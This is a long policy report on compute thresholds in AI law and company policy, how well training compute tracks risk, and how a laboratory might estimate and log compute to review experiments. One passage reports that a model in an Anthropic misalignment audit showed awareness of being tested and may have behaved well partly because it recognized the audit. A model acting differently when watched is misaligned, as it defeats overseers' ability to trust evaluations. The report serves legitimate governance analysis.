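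As a rule of thumb, the same guidelines treat a company that modifies somebody else's model as a provider in its own right if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For an original model that took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, the threshold would be 10²⁵ FLOP. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original model's training compute, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP if the original model poses systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ FLOP otherwise.

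Almost all fine-tuning would fall far short of the threshold. Heim and Koessler considered 1% of pretraining compute usual for fine-tuning, which for the model in this example would be 3 × 10²³ FLOP, about one thirty-third of the amount needed. The rule reasonably spares small companies from responsibility for a model they barely changed, but it would be a poor guide to whether the change was dangerous. It also does not apply to a laboratory that keeps training its own model, because the laboratory adds the new compute to that model's total.

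Companies can show that they comply with the Act by following a voluntary Code of Practice. In the passage that METR reproduces, signatories agree to define tiers of systemic risk by model capabilities, including at least one tier that their model has not reached. Signatories also agree to run lighter tests at suitable points during a model's life, and they may define those points by training compute, time or stage of development. A company could meet this part of the code with a rule like Anthropic's old fourfold one.

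Most experiments fall outside these tiers. The EU AI Act does not cover research, testing or development on a model before it reaches the market or goes into service. The European Commission also treats a model's lifecycle as beginning at the start of its large pretraining run, which excludes the small runs that prepare for it.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes operations the developer uses for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model that it intends to exceed that threshold, so it can have duties before the model exists.

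The heaviest duties apply to large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, including affiliates. They must publish and follow a safety framework, and send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. Smaller frontier developers must still publish basic information when they release a new frontier model and report critical safety incidents, generally within 15 days.

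The revenue test spares companies that could not easily afford the paperwork, but revenue is a poor measure of danger. A start-up with large investments and few customers could train a model as capable as a large competitor's and be required to tell the public much less about it.

The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing for frontier models, and it included some models distilled from a frontier model at a cost of more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would bring it closer to California's law. The amended version uses the threshold of 10²⁶ operations and the $500 million revenue test, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, and takes effect on January 1, 2027.

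Illinois has since passed a law that also combines a 10²⁶ compute threshold with a revenue test. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the three states' laws as measures on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

Company policies came first and shaped these laws. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes company frameworks as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's rules. The influence is clear in California, where the compute threshold and revenue test determine which companies the law covers, and a large developer must then describe its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, which may have several tiers. The state does not set these capability thresholds.

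The table lists the main compute rules and, for comparison, Anthropic's former rule. The rules also differ in which operations they include, which affects how close a given model is to a threshold.

| Rule | Threshold | What is counted | Main duty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's former policy | 4 times the last fully assessed model, or six months of later improvements | Effective compute, measured by test performance | Full capability assessment | Replaced in February 2026 |
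| Meta's framework | 10²⁶ operations, or high capability | Training, including material fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Risk assessment and rating before deployment | Company policy since April 2026 |
| METR's template | 4 times the last evaluated model, or six months, once the cheap tests are exceeded | Effective compute | Full capability evaluation | Example for companies to adapt |
| EU, general-purpose models | 10²³ FLOP, with certain abilities | Cumulative training compute | Documentation, copyright policy and data summary | Applies since August 2025 |
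| EU, systemic risk | 10²⁵ FLOP | Cumulative training compute | Notification, evaluation, risk reduction and incident reports | Applies since August 2025; Commission enforcement powers since August 2026 |
| EU, modified models | One third of the original's compute | Compute used for the modification | Modifier takes on a provider's duties | Commission guideline |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations; over $500 million revenue for the heaviest duties | Original training plus later material changes | Safety framework, public reports and incident reports | In force since January 2026 |
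| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations and over $500 million revenue | Training compute | Safety framework and incident reports | Enacted; takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois law | 10²⁶ operations and a revenue test | Training compute | Safety framework, transparency and incident reports | Enacted |

### What a laboratory would have to add

A laboratory could comply with every rule in the table and still have no procedure for reviewing experiments. The American threshold is half a million times the compute used in the one-day ablation from the earlier example. Lowering the legal thresholds to suit experiments would not be enough, because the laws also differ on which compute counts when work starts from an existing model.

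A researcher might take her laboratory's own model, trained with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and fine-tune it on virology papers with another 10²¹ FLOP. If the laboratory counts total compute, as California does, the experiment exceeds the threshold. If it counts only the added compute, as the European rule for modifiers does, she could use about 67,000 times as much before the work needed review. The committee would review all work on the best models under the first method and almost none of it under the second.

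The laboratory would therefore need to record both the starting model and the added compute. It could adapt Meta's inheritance rule so that an experiment starts in the tier of the model it modifies. Routine work could then move to a lighter tier if its data and purpose met written criteria for being familiar and harmless.

The timing would also have to change. Most of the company rules take effect around release, and several of the legal duties are to publish or report something. Review can prevent harm from an experiment only if it happens before the job starts. METR's safety case is a useful model for very large runs, but requiring outside approval for a one-hour ablation would be absurd. For small jobs, the laboratory could automatically run a few quick tests on each new checkpoint and require review of the next job if a score crossed a limit. This would catch some surprises, though only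 after the first job had produced them.

Anthropic plans to build part of the necessary record. For highly automated research, it intends to have an "eyes on everything" system that would collect logs of all critical AI development and use AI to analyze them for security threats, worrying behavior by people or AI systems, and training that conflicts with the company's published principles for its models. Such a system could show that a dangerous experiment was under way. To prevent one, Anthropic would also have to connect the system to its job-scheduling software and give someone the authority to refuse a run.

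## How well training compute tracks risk

Compute thresholds in laws and company policies are based on the assumption that larger training runs tend to produce more dangerous models. Heim and Koessler break this assumption into three correlations: training compute with pretraining loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk. None is perfect, so they consider compute only "a very crude proxy" for risk.

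Each imperfect link between compute and risk weakens the correlation between them. If each of the three links were a linear relationship with a correlation of 0.8, and each quantity depended only on the one before it, the correlation between compute and risk would be 0.8³, or about 0.51. Compute would then account for only about a quarter of the variation in risk. These numbers are hypothetical, and nobody has measured the real ones, partly because there is no agreed scale for risk.

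### From compute to loss

The evidence is strongest for the first link. When researchers train models of one design on one kind of data at increasing sizes, the loss falls along a smooth curve, a regularity known as a scaling law. A common form is

L(C) = E + A × C^(−α)

where L is the loss and C the training compute. E is the loss that no amount of compute would remove, since text is partly unpredictable. Researchers estimate E, A and α from the results of smaller runs. With α at 0.05, about the value in early work on language models, ten times as much compute cuts the removable part of the loss by about 11%. Halving it takes about a million times as much.

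Laboratories risk a lot of money on scaling curves. The online guide *Scaling Laws* describes pretraining as a one-shot decision, because a team may not learn that it chose the wrong model size until it has used the compute.

But each curve of performance against compute applies to only one combination of architecture, data and training algorithm. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) cites research in which removing duplicate or unhelpful text let a model reach the same performance with less compute. A team can also waste compute by training a very large model on too little text. Heim and Koessler claim a direct relationship only "for a given model architecture and training algorithm", and many of a laboratory's experiments are meant to change the architecture or the algorithm.

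### From loss to capability

Loss measures a model's average error over all the text it tries to predict, while a reviewer worries about a few particular abilities. Lower loss usually goes with better results on practical tasks, but Heim and Koessler note that larger models did worse than smaller ones on some tasks. In some of those cases, further scaling restored the usual pattern.

Other abilities seem to appear suddenly, but some of these jumps come from how the tests are scored. If a task has ten steps that must all be right, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes the task in about 11% of attempts. That rises to 35% when the model gets each step right 90% of the time, and to 60% at 95%. The underlying skill improves gradually, but a test that records only complete successes would show a jump. The jump still matters to a reviewer, because a partly completed cyberattack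 may do no damage.

Hooker thinks the field has a poor record of predicting models' abilities. A team may therefore forecast its next model's loss accurately and still not know what the model will be able to do.

The relationship between loss and capability also appears unstable. OpenAI recently published a measure of loss for 13 of its base models, all tested on the same sample of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the measure fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. In its report on the loss figures, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 said that scores on a broad capability index did not speed up to match. Some of the acceleration may be specific to predicting code, or the index may be slow to reflect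 the models' gains.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that Epoch's capability index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, around the time that laboratories turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. Loss hardly changed between OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 on Anthropic's version of the index, against 149 for o3. 机器之心 attributes o3's higher score to post-training.

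*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) warned that laws on frontier AI largely assumed that capability came from larger pretraining. It also cited growing evidence that pretraining might be "hitting a wall". OpenAI's 2026 figures are evidence against that second claim, but the criticism of the laws is better supported, because o3 outperformed a model with better pretraining.

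### From capability to harm

Heim and Koessler give two reasons to expect more capable models to be riskier. Such models can do more damage if someone misuses them or if they pursue the wrong goals. People also use them more widely and rely on them more, so their failures matter more. The second reason hardly applies to most experiments, because a model trained for an ablation has no customers. A reviewer would care mainly about what an employee or a thief could do with the model, and what it could do as an agent on the company's own systems.

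Much of the risk depends on circumstances outside the model. Heim and Koessler mention whether AI helps attackers more than defenders, how many people want to cause harm, and how well institutions cope with attacks and accidents. A model that could find serious flaws in common software would be less dangerous once companies had used similar models to fix those flaws, even though its training compute would be the same.

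Some risks may fall as models improve, because more capable models tend to be more accurate and harder to trick. In 2024, Heim and Koessler thought it impossible to say whether this effect outweighs the risks that grow with capability. Anthropic has since published a little evidence on misaligned behavior. 机器之心 reports an automated audit of four models that went through post-training together, in which a lower score means less misbehavior. Scores fell steadily with model size, from 3.19 for the smallest, Claude Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for the largest, Claude Fable 5.2.

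Kaplan calls this preliminary, according to the same report. Fable 5.2 showed the most awareness of being tested, so it may have behaved well partly because it recognized the audit. Even if the improvement is real, the expected harm from a larger model could still be higher, because in the earlier formula it might have a lower *p* but a much higher *H*.

Other harms do grow with model size. Hooker cites evidence that larger models produce more toxic text and memorize more rare training data, which can expose private information. But both effects appear far below 10²⁵ FLOP. If governments set legal thresholds at 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ to mark where danger begins, they must mean some other danger, and Hooker complains that they have not explained which one or why they chose those numbers.

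### Compute as a first filter

Because training compute is a crude proxy for risk, Heim and Koessler argue that it should trigger only light, provisional requirements, and that burdensome, lasting ones need a better measure. Crossing a compute threshold could oblige a company to notify the government and test the model, and the test results would then determine the safeguards. A company might have to take some precautions based on compute alone, but it could drop them if they proved unnecessary.

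Supporters of compute thresholds prefer compute to benchmarks because a developer knows it before there is a model to test, and because cloud providers can confirm how much a customer used without seeing the model's design or data. Benchmarks also go out of date, and a developer might lower a score without changing the model much, whereas using less compute with the same training recipe makes the model worse. Compute also tracks cost, so a high threshold spares small companies. In 2024 Heim and Koessler estimated, on optimistic assumptions, that the chips for a training run of 10²⁵ operations would cost about $7 million, and those for a run of 10²⁶ about $70 million.

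Only part of this case for using training compute applies to a laboratory's internal review. All the experiments belong to one rich company, so sparing small developers is irrelevant. The laboratory also doesn't need a cloud provider to confirm its own records, unless it has made promises to outsiders. But the compute figure is still easy to obtain and available before the job starts, which is a large advantage for a tiered scheme.

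Hooker concludes that compute thresholds, as governments have used them, are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". The main evidence is a list of small models that beat much larger ones. Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), easily outperformed Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. Aya 23 8B beat BLOOM 176B with 4.5% of the parameters. Hooker also found that, on a public leaderboard of open models, a growing number of models above 13 billion parameters scored below the best model under that size.

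These comparisons are less damaging than they look because they use parameter counts rather than compute. Training compute also depends on the amount of text. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), while Falcon 180B was trained on about 3.5 trillion. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, Llama took about 7 × 10²³ FLOP and Falcon about 4 × 10²⁴. Falcon was therefore 22 times as large but used only about five times as much compute. It still performed worse, which supports Hooker's point that the recipe matters. Llama was also several months newer, so the comparison is better evidence of change over time than of differences between models of the same date.

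Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker's essay "lacks nuance" about what the thresholds are for. If crossing one only starts an inquiry, the developer of a harmless large model has to do only some tests and paperwork. This is a good answer to the complaint that thresholds catch too many models, but a weaker one to the complaint that they miss dangerous ones, because a model below the threshold never reaches the inquiry, where a better measure would correct the mistake. Heim and Koessler judge that models below a well-chosen threshold are highly unlikely to cause large-scale harm. They leave some of the exceptions to other laws. Hooker doubts that their judgment will stay true as methods change.

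Hooker disagrees with Heim and Koessler less than the tone suggests. Both sides think compute alone should not decide what precautions a model needs, and both expect any fixed threshold to become outdated. Hooker proposes a threshold that adjusts automatically to the distribution of each year's models, together with an index of several measures. Heim and Koessler also want regulators to update thresholds and add other metrics where they can. They still disagree about whether a flawed filter is worth using in the meantime. That choice is easier for a laboratory than for a government, because a laboratory can also look at the data, the starting model and the purpose of each job.

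### How better algorithms move the line

Even if compute ranked today's models perfectly, better algorithms would gradually change what a given amount of it buys. If the efficiency of training improves by a factor *g* each year, the compute needed for a fixed level of capability after *t* years is

C(t) = C(0) / g^t

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) puts many benchmarks on a common scale and estimates that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that took 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ a year later and 2.8 × 10²⁴ after two years.

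*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gave an earlier, slower estimate. It found that the compute language models needed to predict text equally well halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. The range was five to 14 months, which corresponds to efficiency gains of about 5.3 to 1.8 times a year. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, mentions rumors of tenfold yearly gains inside AI companies.

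| Yearly gain | Basis | 10²⁶ FLOP becomes, after one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 times | Text prediction, 2012–2023 | 3.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 4.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 6 times | Combined benchmarks | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²³ |
| 10 times | Rumor | 10²⁵ | 10²⁴ | 10²³ |

Compounded over three years, the fastest and slowest estimated rates of algorithmic progress give results that differ by a factor of more than 40, so a regulator who wanted to correct a threshold for this progress would have to choose between very different corrections. The estimates differ partly because researchers measured different things: text prediction mostly reflects pretraining, while benchmark scores also reflect improvements in post-training. The estimates also cover different periods, and progress may have sped up.

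At any of the three rates, a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would become much weaker within a few years. The US government first used that number in an executive order of October 2023, since revoked. If the sixfold rate had held for the next three years, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in late 2026 would match a run of about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP with 2023 methods.

### Gains that small tests miss

Using a single yearly rate means assuming that each improvement helps small and large runs equally, but many don't. In the scaling-law formula, a change that lowers A helps by a similar proportion at every size, while one that raises α helps more as compute grows. Davidson illustrates this with invented numbers for a mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the model processes each piece of text. The design might make a run of 10²⁰ FLOP 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10²⁵ FLOP four times as efficient.

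Experimental evidence supports a large effect of this kind. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) started from an estimate that algorithms had become about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. When they tested major innovations in small ablations, they could account for less than a tenfold gain. They could account for much more with experiments across a range of sizes. Most of the total gain came from replacing the LSTM, an older kind of network, with the transformer, whose advantage grows with compute.

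This makes the measured rate of progress depend on the method of comparison. In another of Davidson's invented examples, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. The 2025 algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the new model, so the gain appears to be a factor of about 3.3. If the company instead ran the 2026 algorithms with 10²⁵ FLOP, the 2025 algorithms might need only 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match the result, a gain of 2.5. Davidson guesses that companies compare their algorithms every few months, so that compute grows little between comparisons and the distortion is small, but only the companies have the data to check this.

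Scale dependence can lead to too little review or too much. A small ablation can make a discovery look trivial when it would greatly strengthen a large run. With the mixture-of-experts numbers, a reviewer who applied the small-scale gain to a planned run of 10²⁵ FLOP would put its effective compute at 1.1 × 10²⁵, when the correct figure was 4 × 10²⁵. Forecasts of effective compute therefore need tests at several sizes. But small runs may also gain less from new algorithms each year than large ones. A laboratory that lowered its compute limit for unreviewed work as fast as algorithms improved at the frontier might then send harmless jobs to review.

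### Frontier models below 10²⁶ operations

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10²⁶ operations. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Kaplan credits rapid algorithmic progress. According to 机器之心, Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said that many of the models used far less than 10²⁶ and that people often overestimate how much compute they took. The 10²⁶ figure includes post-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post.

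This is a problem for a fixed threshold of 10²⁶. California and New York use that number to define a frontier model, so some of the most capable models available fall outside the definition. Anthropic would still have duties under those laws if any of its other models crossed the threshold, but a newer company could reach the same level of capability without ever training a larger model and have no duties. Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without any single run above 10²⁶, even if it put no limit on the pace of its research. Anthropic has argued since June for a lower legal threshold.

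This threshold has therefore missed the models that matter, as Hooker warned a threshold might. Heim and Koessler also expected better algorithms to weaken the link between a given threshold and risk, but only gradually. The threshold became outdated after three years, and legislators were still writing it into new laws in 2025.

The disclosure is consistent with compute still being important. Anthropic's spending on compute has grown about fourfold a year, according to You's findings, and Kaplan still calls it perhaps the most important resource in AI research. Much of that compute goes to experiments and synthetic data, so the amount used to train a single model now reflects less of what went into producing it. For this reason, a METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) called perplexity "directionally much better than just compute".

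Anthropic gave no totals by model, so its disclosure doesn't show whether its more capable models took more compute to train. Suppose its weakest 2026 release took 10²⁵ operations and its strongest 3 × 10²⁶, with the others in order between them. Compute would then rank the models perfectly by capability, even though most of them fell below the legal threshold. But if a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations beat one trained with 10²⁶, compute would rank those two in the wrong order. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, guesses that the Mythos and Fable models exceeded 10²⁶, as Opus 5.5 probably did, and that several earlier Opus models did not. That would fit the first case, but Nesov is guessing from outside Anthropic.

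The statement also covers only released models. By November, Anthropic had an internal model that scored 186.3 on its capability index, well above the 179.4 of Fable 5.2, its best released model. Nobody outside the company knows how much compute the internal model took.

### Ranking runs today and holding a line for years

Compute does not need to track risk nearly as closely when a laboratory is sorting this week's jobs as when a legislature is setting a legal threshold. The laboratory's current runs share most of their algorithms, so an improvement that made them all six times as efficient would multiply each run's effective compute by six and leave their order unchanged.

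A run at the American threshold uses half a million times as much compute as the one-day ablation in the earlier example. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, they would take more than seven years to close that gap, and longer if small runs benefit less. A laboratory can therefore be fairly confident that the ablation produces the weaker model, provided both models are trained from scratch. It should be much less confident about ranking two large runs within a factor of ten of each other, because better data or post-training could easily reverse the order.

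A fixed compute threshold becomes outdated even if compute still ranks jobs correctly. The hypothetical laboratory sends jobs above 10²³ FLOP to a committee and leaves those below 10²¹ FLOP unreviewed. After two years of sixfold annual efficiency gains, a job of 2.8 × 10²¹ FLOP could do what once took 10²³, but it would not go to the committee. The largest unreviewed job could do what once took 3.6 × 10²² FLOP, 36 times the original limit.

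If the committee worries about a specific ability, such as helping someone make a pathogen, it has to lower its compute threshold as that ability takes less compute to achieve. If it wants to see the few runs most likely to produce something new, it can review the largest runs each month, whatever their absolute size. Hooker's self-adjusting threshold works in the second way, but it selects the same share of runs every year, even if most runs have become dangerous.

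Ranking jobs by added compute also works only when they have the same starting point. A small fine-tuning job on the laboratory's best model may produce a far more capable model than a pretraining run that uses a thousand times as much compute.

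## Estimating and recording the compute of a run

A laboratory that sorts jobs by size needs a compute figure for each job before the job starts. If the job builds on an existing model, the laboratory also needs a figure for all the compute used to develop that model. A law journal article, *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, notes that no agreed standard exists for measuring training compute, and that most estimates cover only the final pretraining run. Engineers can estimate compute either by counting the arithmetic operations the model requires or by multiplying the speed of the chips by the time they run.

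### Counting from the model

For most language models, a short formula gives a good estimate:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the training compute, N the number of parameters the model uses for each token, and D the number of tokens it processes in training.

The 6 is the number of operations that training takes per parameter per token. In the forward pass, the model makes a prediction by multiplying each parameter by a number and adding the result to a running sum, which takes two operations. In the backward pass, the software works out how to reduce the error. It does two similar calculations for each parameter, one to find how the parameter should change and one to carry the error back to the previous layer. These take four operations, for a total of six.

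A model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, therefore takes

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

which is a little under two-thirds of the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

Researchers often freeze some parameters during fine-tuning. A frozen parameter takes four operations instead of six, because the software no longer calculates how to change it. Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues (2025) point this out in *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study for the European Commission's research center.

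D counts repeated text each time the model trains on it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the example of a model with 2.6 billion parameters trained 164 times on the same 61 billion tokens, or about 10 trillion tokens in total. Training took about 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP. Counting each token only once would have given about 10²¹ FLOP.

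The formula leaves out most of the computation for attention, which relates each token to the others in the text. As a fraction of the rest of the computation, attention adds roughly the number of tokens in the text divided by 12 times the model's width (the number of values the model uses to represent each token). Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has a width of 16,384, so attention adds about 4% for texts of 8,000 tokens and 67% for texts of 131,000. Only about 5% of its training used such long texts, so Erben and colleagues find that the simple estimate, 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, is about 6% lower than a detailed one of 4.06 × 10²⁵.

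The European Commission appears to misstate this condition. It compares the length of the text with the number of parameters instead of the model's width. By that test, the formula would be safe to use for a model with a billion parameters reading texts of a billion tokens, even though attention would account for nearly all the computation.

### Counting from the hardware

The second method needs no details of the model:

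C = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilization

Utilization is the share of the chips' peak speed that the job achieves. Suppose a laboratory runs 16,000 chips for 60 days, each with a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations per second, at 40% utilization. Sixty days is about 5.2 million seconds, so the total is

16,000 × (5.2 × 10⁶) × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for the results of earlier calculations. Erben and colleagues give 20% to 60% as the usual range of utilization for training language models. In this example, the total would be between 1.7 × 10²⁵ and 5.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

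The assumed utilization can decide a job's tier. The researcher in the earlier example asked for 512 A100 chips for two weeks. At full speed the job would use 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, above the hypothetical laboratory's threshold of 10²³ for committee approval. At 40% utilization it would use 7.7 × 10²², so it would not go to the committee. The rule has to specify which figure to use. Full speed seems the better choice for sorting jobs in advance, because everyone knows the number and the job cannot exceed it. The laboratory can record the actual utilization afterwards.

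The two methods give similar estimates when the inputs are good. Erben and colleagues compared them for 23 models whose developers had disclosed enough information, and found that the estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. They propose that companies report both estimates and that regulators use the geometric mean, which is the square root of the two estimates' product. When the estimates differ by a factor of 1.4, this mean is about 18% above the lower one.

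This check works only if the estimates are independent. Engineers often calculate utilization by multiplying the tokens processed per second by 6N and dividing by the chips' peak speed. If they then put that utilization into the hardware formula, they get 6ND back, and the two methods agree whether or not N is right. They also can't rely on the utilization that monitoring software displays, because it is often just the share of time a chip was doing anything. A chip can be busy all day and still run at a third of its peak speed. The laboratory would need on-chip counters that record operations to get an independent figure.

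### Where the estimates go wrong

In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only some of the parameters. Suppose a model has 600 billion parameters but uses 40 billion for each token, and trains on 10 trillion tokens. The formula gives 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP with the 40 billion active parameters and 3.6 × 10²⁵ with all 600 billion. The second figure is 15 times too high and would wrongly put the model above the EU's threshold.

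Low-precision arithmetic mainly affects the hardware method. Halving the number of bits used to store each number usually doubles a chip's speed. Nvidia's H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers and about twice as many on 8-bit ones. An engineer who enters the 16-bit speed for an 8-bit run at the same utilization will report half the true total.

The European Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision. That seems reasonable for a measure meant to track capability, because Erben and colleagues report that a model trained in 32-bit arithmetic performs only slightly better than one trained with the same number of 16-bit operations. Their suggestion that BitNet, an experimental design that replaces most multiplications with additions, could need as little as 0.16ND of compute is less convincing. They derive that number from the energy saved,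 but an addition is still one operation even though it uses less electricity than a multiplication.

Failed runs cause a different kind of error. When a chip breaks down, the job usually restarts from its last checkpoint and repeats some steps. At 100,000 chips, this happens about every half hour. The waste can still be small. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that failures every three hours reduced utilization in Llama 3's training by only about 1%. Abandoning a whole run wastes much more compute. If a team gives up after 40 days and starts again with a run that takes 60, it has used its chips for 100 days, but the token count of the finished model covers only the last 60.

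The model-based estimate can be least accurate for reinforcement learning, because the model has to generate attempts before it can learn from them. Generating a token requires only a forward pass, or about 2N operations, while training on it takes 6N. If a laboratory generates ten attempts for each one it trains on, generation takes 20N operations for every 6N of training. Applying 6ND to the training examples would then count only 23% of the compute.

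The gap was much larger for AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, which learned by playing against itself. It searched possible continuations before each move, which took about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP. Training on the move then took about 10¹¹ FLOP. Counting only the training would have missed more than 99% of the computation.

The hardware method can include all of this only if the log covers the chips that generate the attempts, which may be separate from those that update the model. The laboratory should also measure the generating chips' utilization separately, because generating text usually uses less of a chip's peak speed than training does.

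### Which operations belong in the total

Besides counting operations, estimating a model's compute requires deciding which of them to attribute to the model. The European Commission has the most detailed official rules on this. Under them, a provider checking whether its model exceeds the threshold for systemic risk should generally include all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities.

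That includes the compute used to generate synthetic training data, unless the data is publicly accessible. If a company generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it must count the compute for all 100. If it merges several models or starts from an existing one, it must include the compute that trained them. It may leave out tests of the finished model, failed experiments, research that helped only by teaching the staff something, and the training of reward models, which score another model's answers.

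In distillation, the provider does not have to count the compute used to train the teacher, the model whose outputs the new one learns from. Suppose a teacher with 400 billion parameters generates a trillion tokens, and a company trains a student model with 10 billion parameters on them. Generating the text takes 8 × 10²³ FLOP and training the student takes 6 × 10²². The student's total is therefore 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP, even if the teacher's training took 2 × 10²⁶. If the text were public, the total would fall to 6 × 10²², although the student would be the same. The Commission leaves out the compute used to generate public synthetic data because a provider may be unable to distinguish it from other public data.

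Erben and colleagues would count any computation that directly updates the final model's parameters or creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state. This includes generating attempts in reinforcement learning, because the current model produces them. It excludes generating a synthetic dataset that other models could reuse. Erben and colleagues concede that this exclusion fits poorly with the AI Act, which lists synthetic data generation among the activities to count.

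These rules can produce totals that differ by far more than any measurement error. Suppose a developer combines ten models, each trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, into a mixture of experts. The Commission's rule gives 10²⁶ FLOP before any further training. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest model, which gives 10²⁵ FLOP. They recognized that developers could hide compute this way but had seen no sign of it becoming common.

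The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, published advice on measurement in 2024. Erben and colleagues consider their approach consistent with many of the Forum's recommendations, though it differs on matters such as fixed reporting timelines. Their rules are therefore a rough guide to what the industry finds workable.

California's SB 53 also counts compute used for later changes to a model but does not specify how to estimate the total. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed, would have treated a covered model as a new model if it was fine-tuned with more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations.

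| Computation | European Commission | Erben and colleagues | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Included | Included | Included |
| Generating private synthetic data | Included, with discarded samples | Excluded if other models could reuse the data | Not specified |
| Training the teacher in distillation | Excluded | Excluded | Not specified |
| Training models that are later merged | Included | Included, with any shared base counted once | Not specified |
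| Discarded branches and exploratory research | Excluded | Excluded | Not specified |
| Allowance for error or omissions | 30% of the reported estimate | Minor operations totaling less than 20% need no detailed tracking | None stated |

The European Commission lets providers choose their estimation method if they document their assumptions and the result is, in their best judgment, accurate to within 30%. A provider that reports 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP could therefore have used as much as 1.04 × 10²⁵, which is over the threshold, without breaking the accuracy rule. This matters little for a law meant to distinguish models by order of magnitude, but a company close to the threshold would be wise to act as if it had crossed it.

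Accounting rules also affect what companies choose to do. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) warn in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* that technical ambiguities create loopholes, and they argue that the rules should not discourage companies from reducing risk. If safety tests counted toward the total, each test would bring a model closer to the threshold, so the Commission's exclusion of testing makes sense. Erben and colleagues oppose a similar exclusion for safety training, because such training is hard to separate from training that makes a model more capable.

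A laboratory reviewing its own experiments would need to adapt these rules. Regulators can ignore a discarded branch because it did not become part of the model on sale, but that branch may be the experiment the laboratory needed to review. The 20% allowance would also exempt most fine-tuning. In one of Erben and colleagues' examples, a round of training on human preferences took about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, compared with about 4 × 10²⁵ for the original model.

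When the laboratory adds a job's compute to the compute the model inherited, it has to trace the model's ancestry to avoid double counting. Suppose two teams fine-tune copies of a base model that took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. One team adds 10²⁴ FLOP and the other adds 3 × 10²⁴, and a third team merges the results. The correct total is 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Adding the two fine-tuned models' totals would count the base twice and give 4.4 × 10²⁵.

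### What the job scheduler can record

Much of this information already passes through the job scheduler, the software that queues jobs and assigns them to chips. The scheduler can log who submitted a job, which chips ran it and for how long. The training code can log which checkpoint it loaded, which data it read and how many tokens it processed. A laboratory could have both write to the same record.

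| Field | Source | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Scheduler | Gives reviewers someone to ask |
| Chip type, number and hours | Scheduler | Hardware estimate |
| Parent job | Scheduler | Connects jobs in the same project |
| Parent model | Training code | Inherited compute and starting tier |
| Data | Training code | Triggers based on content |
| Active parameters, tokens and number format | Training code | Model-based estimate, and the right peak speed for the hardware estimate |
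| Purpose | Researcher | Choice of reviewer and tier |
| Expected compute | Researcher, with a calculator built into the submission form | Tier before the run |

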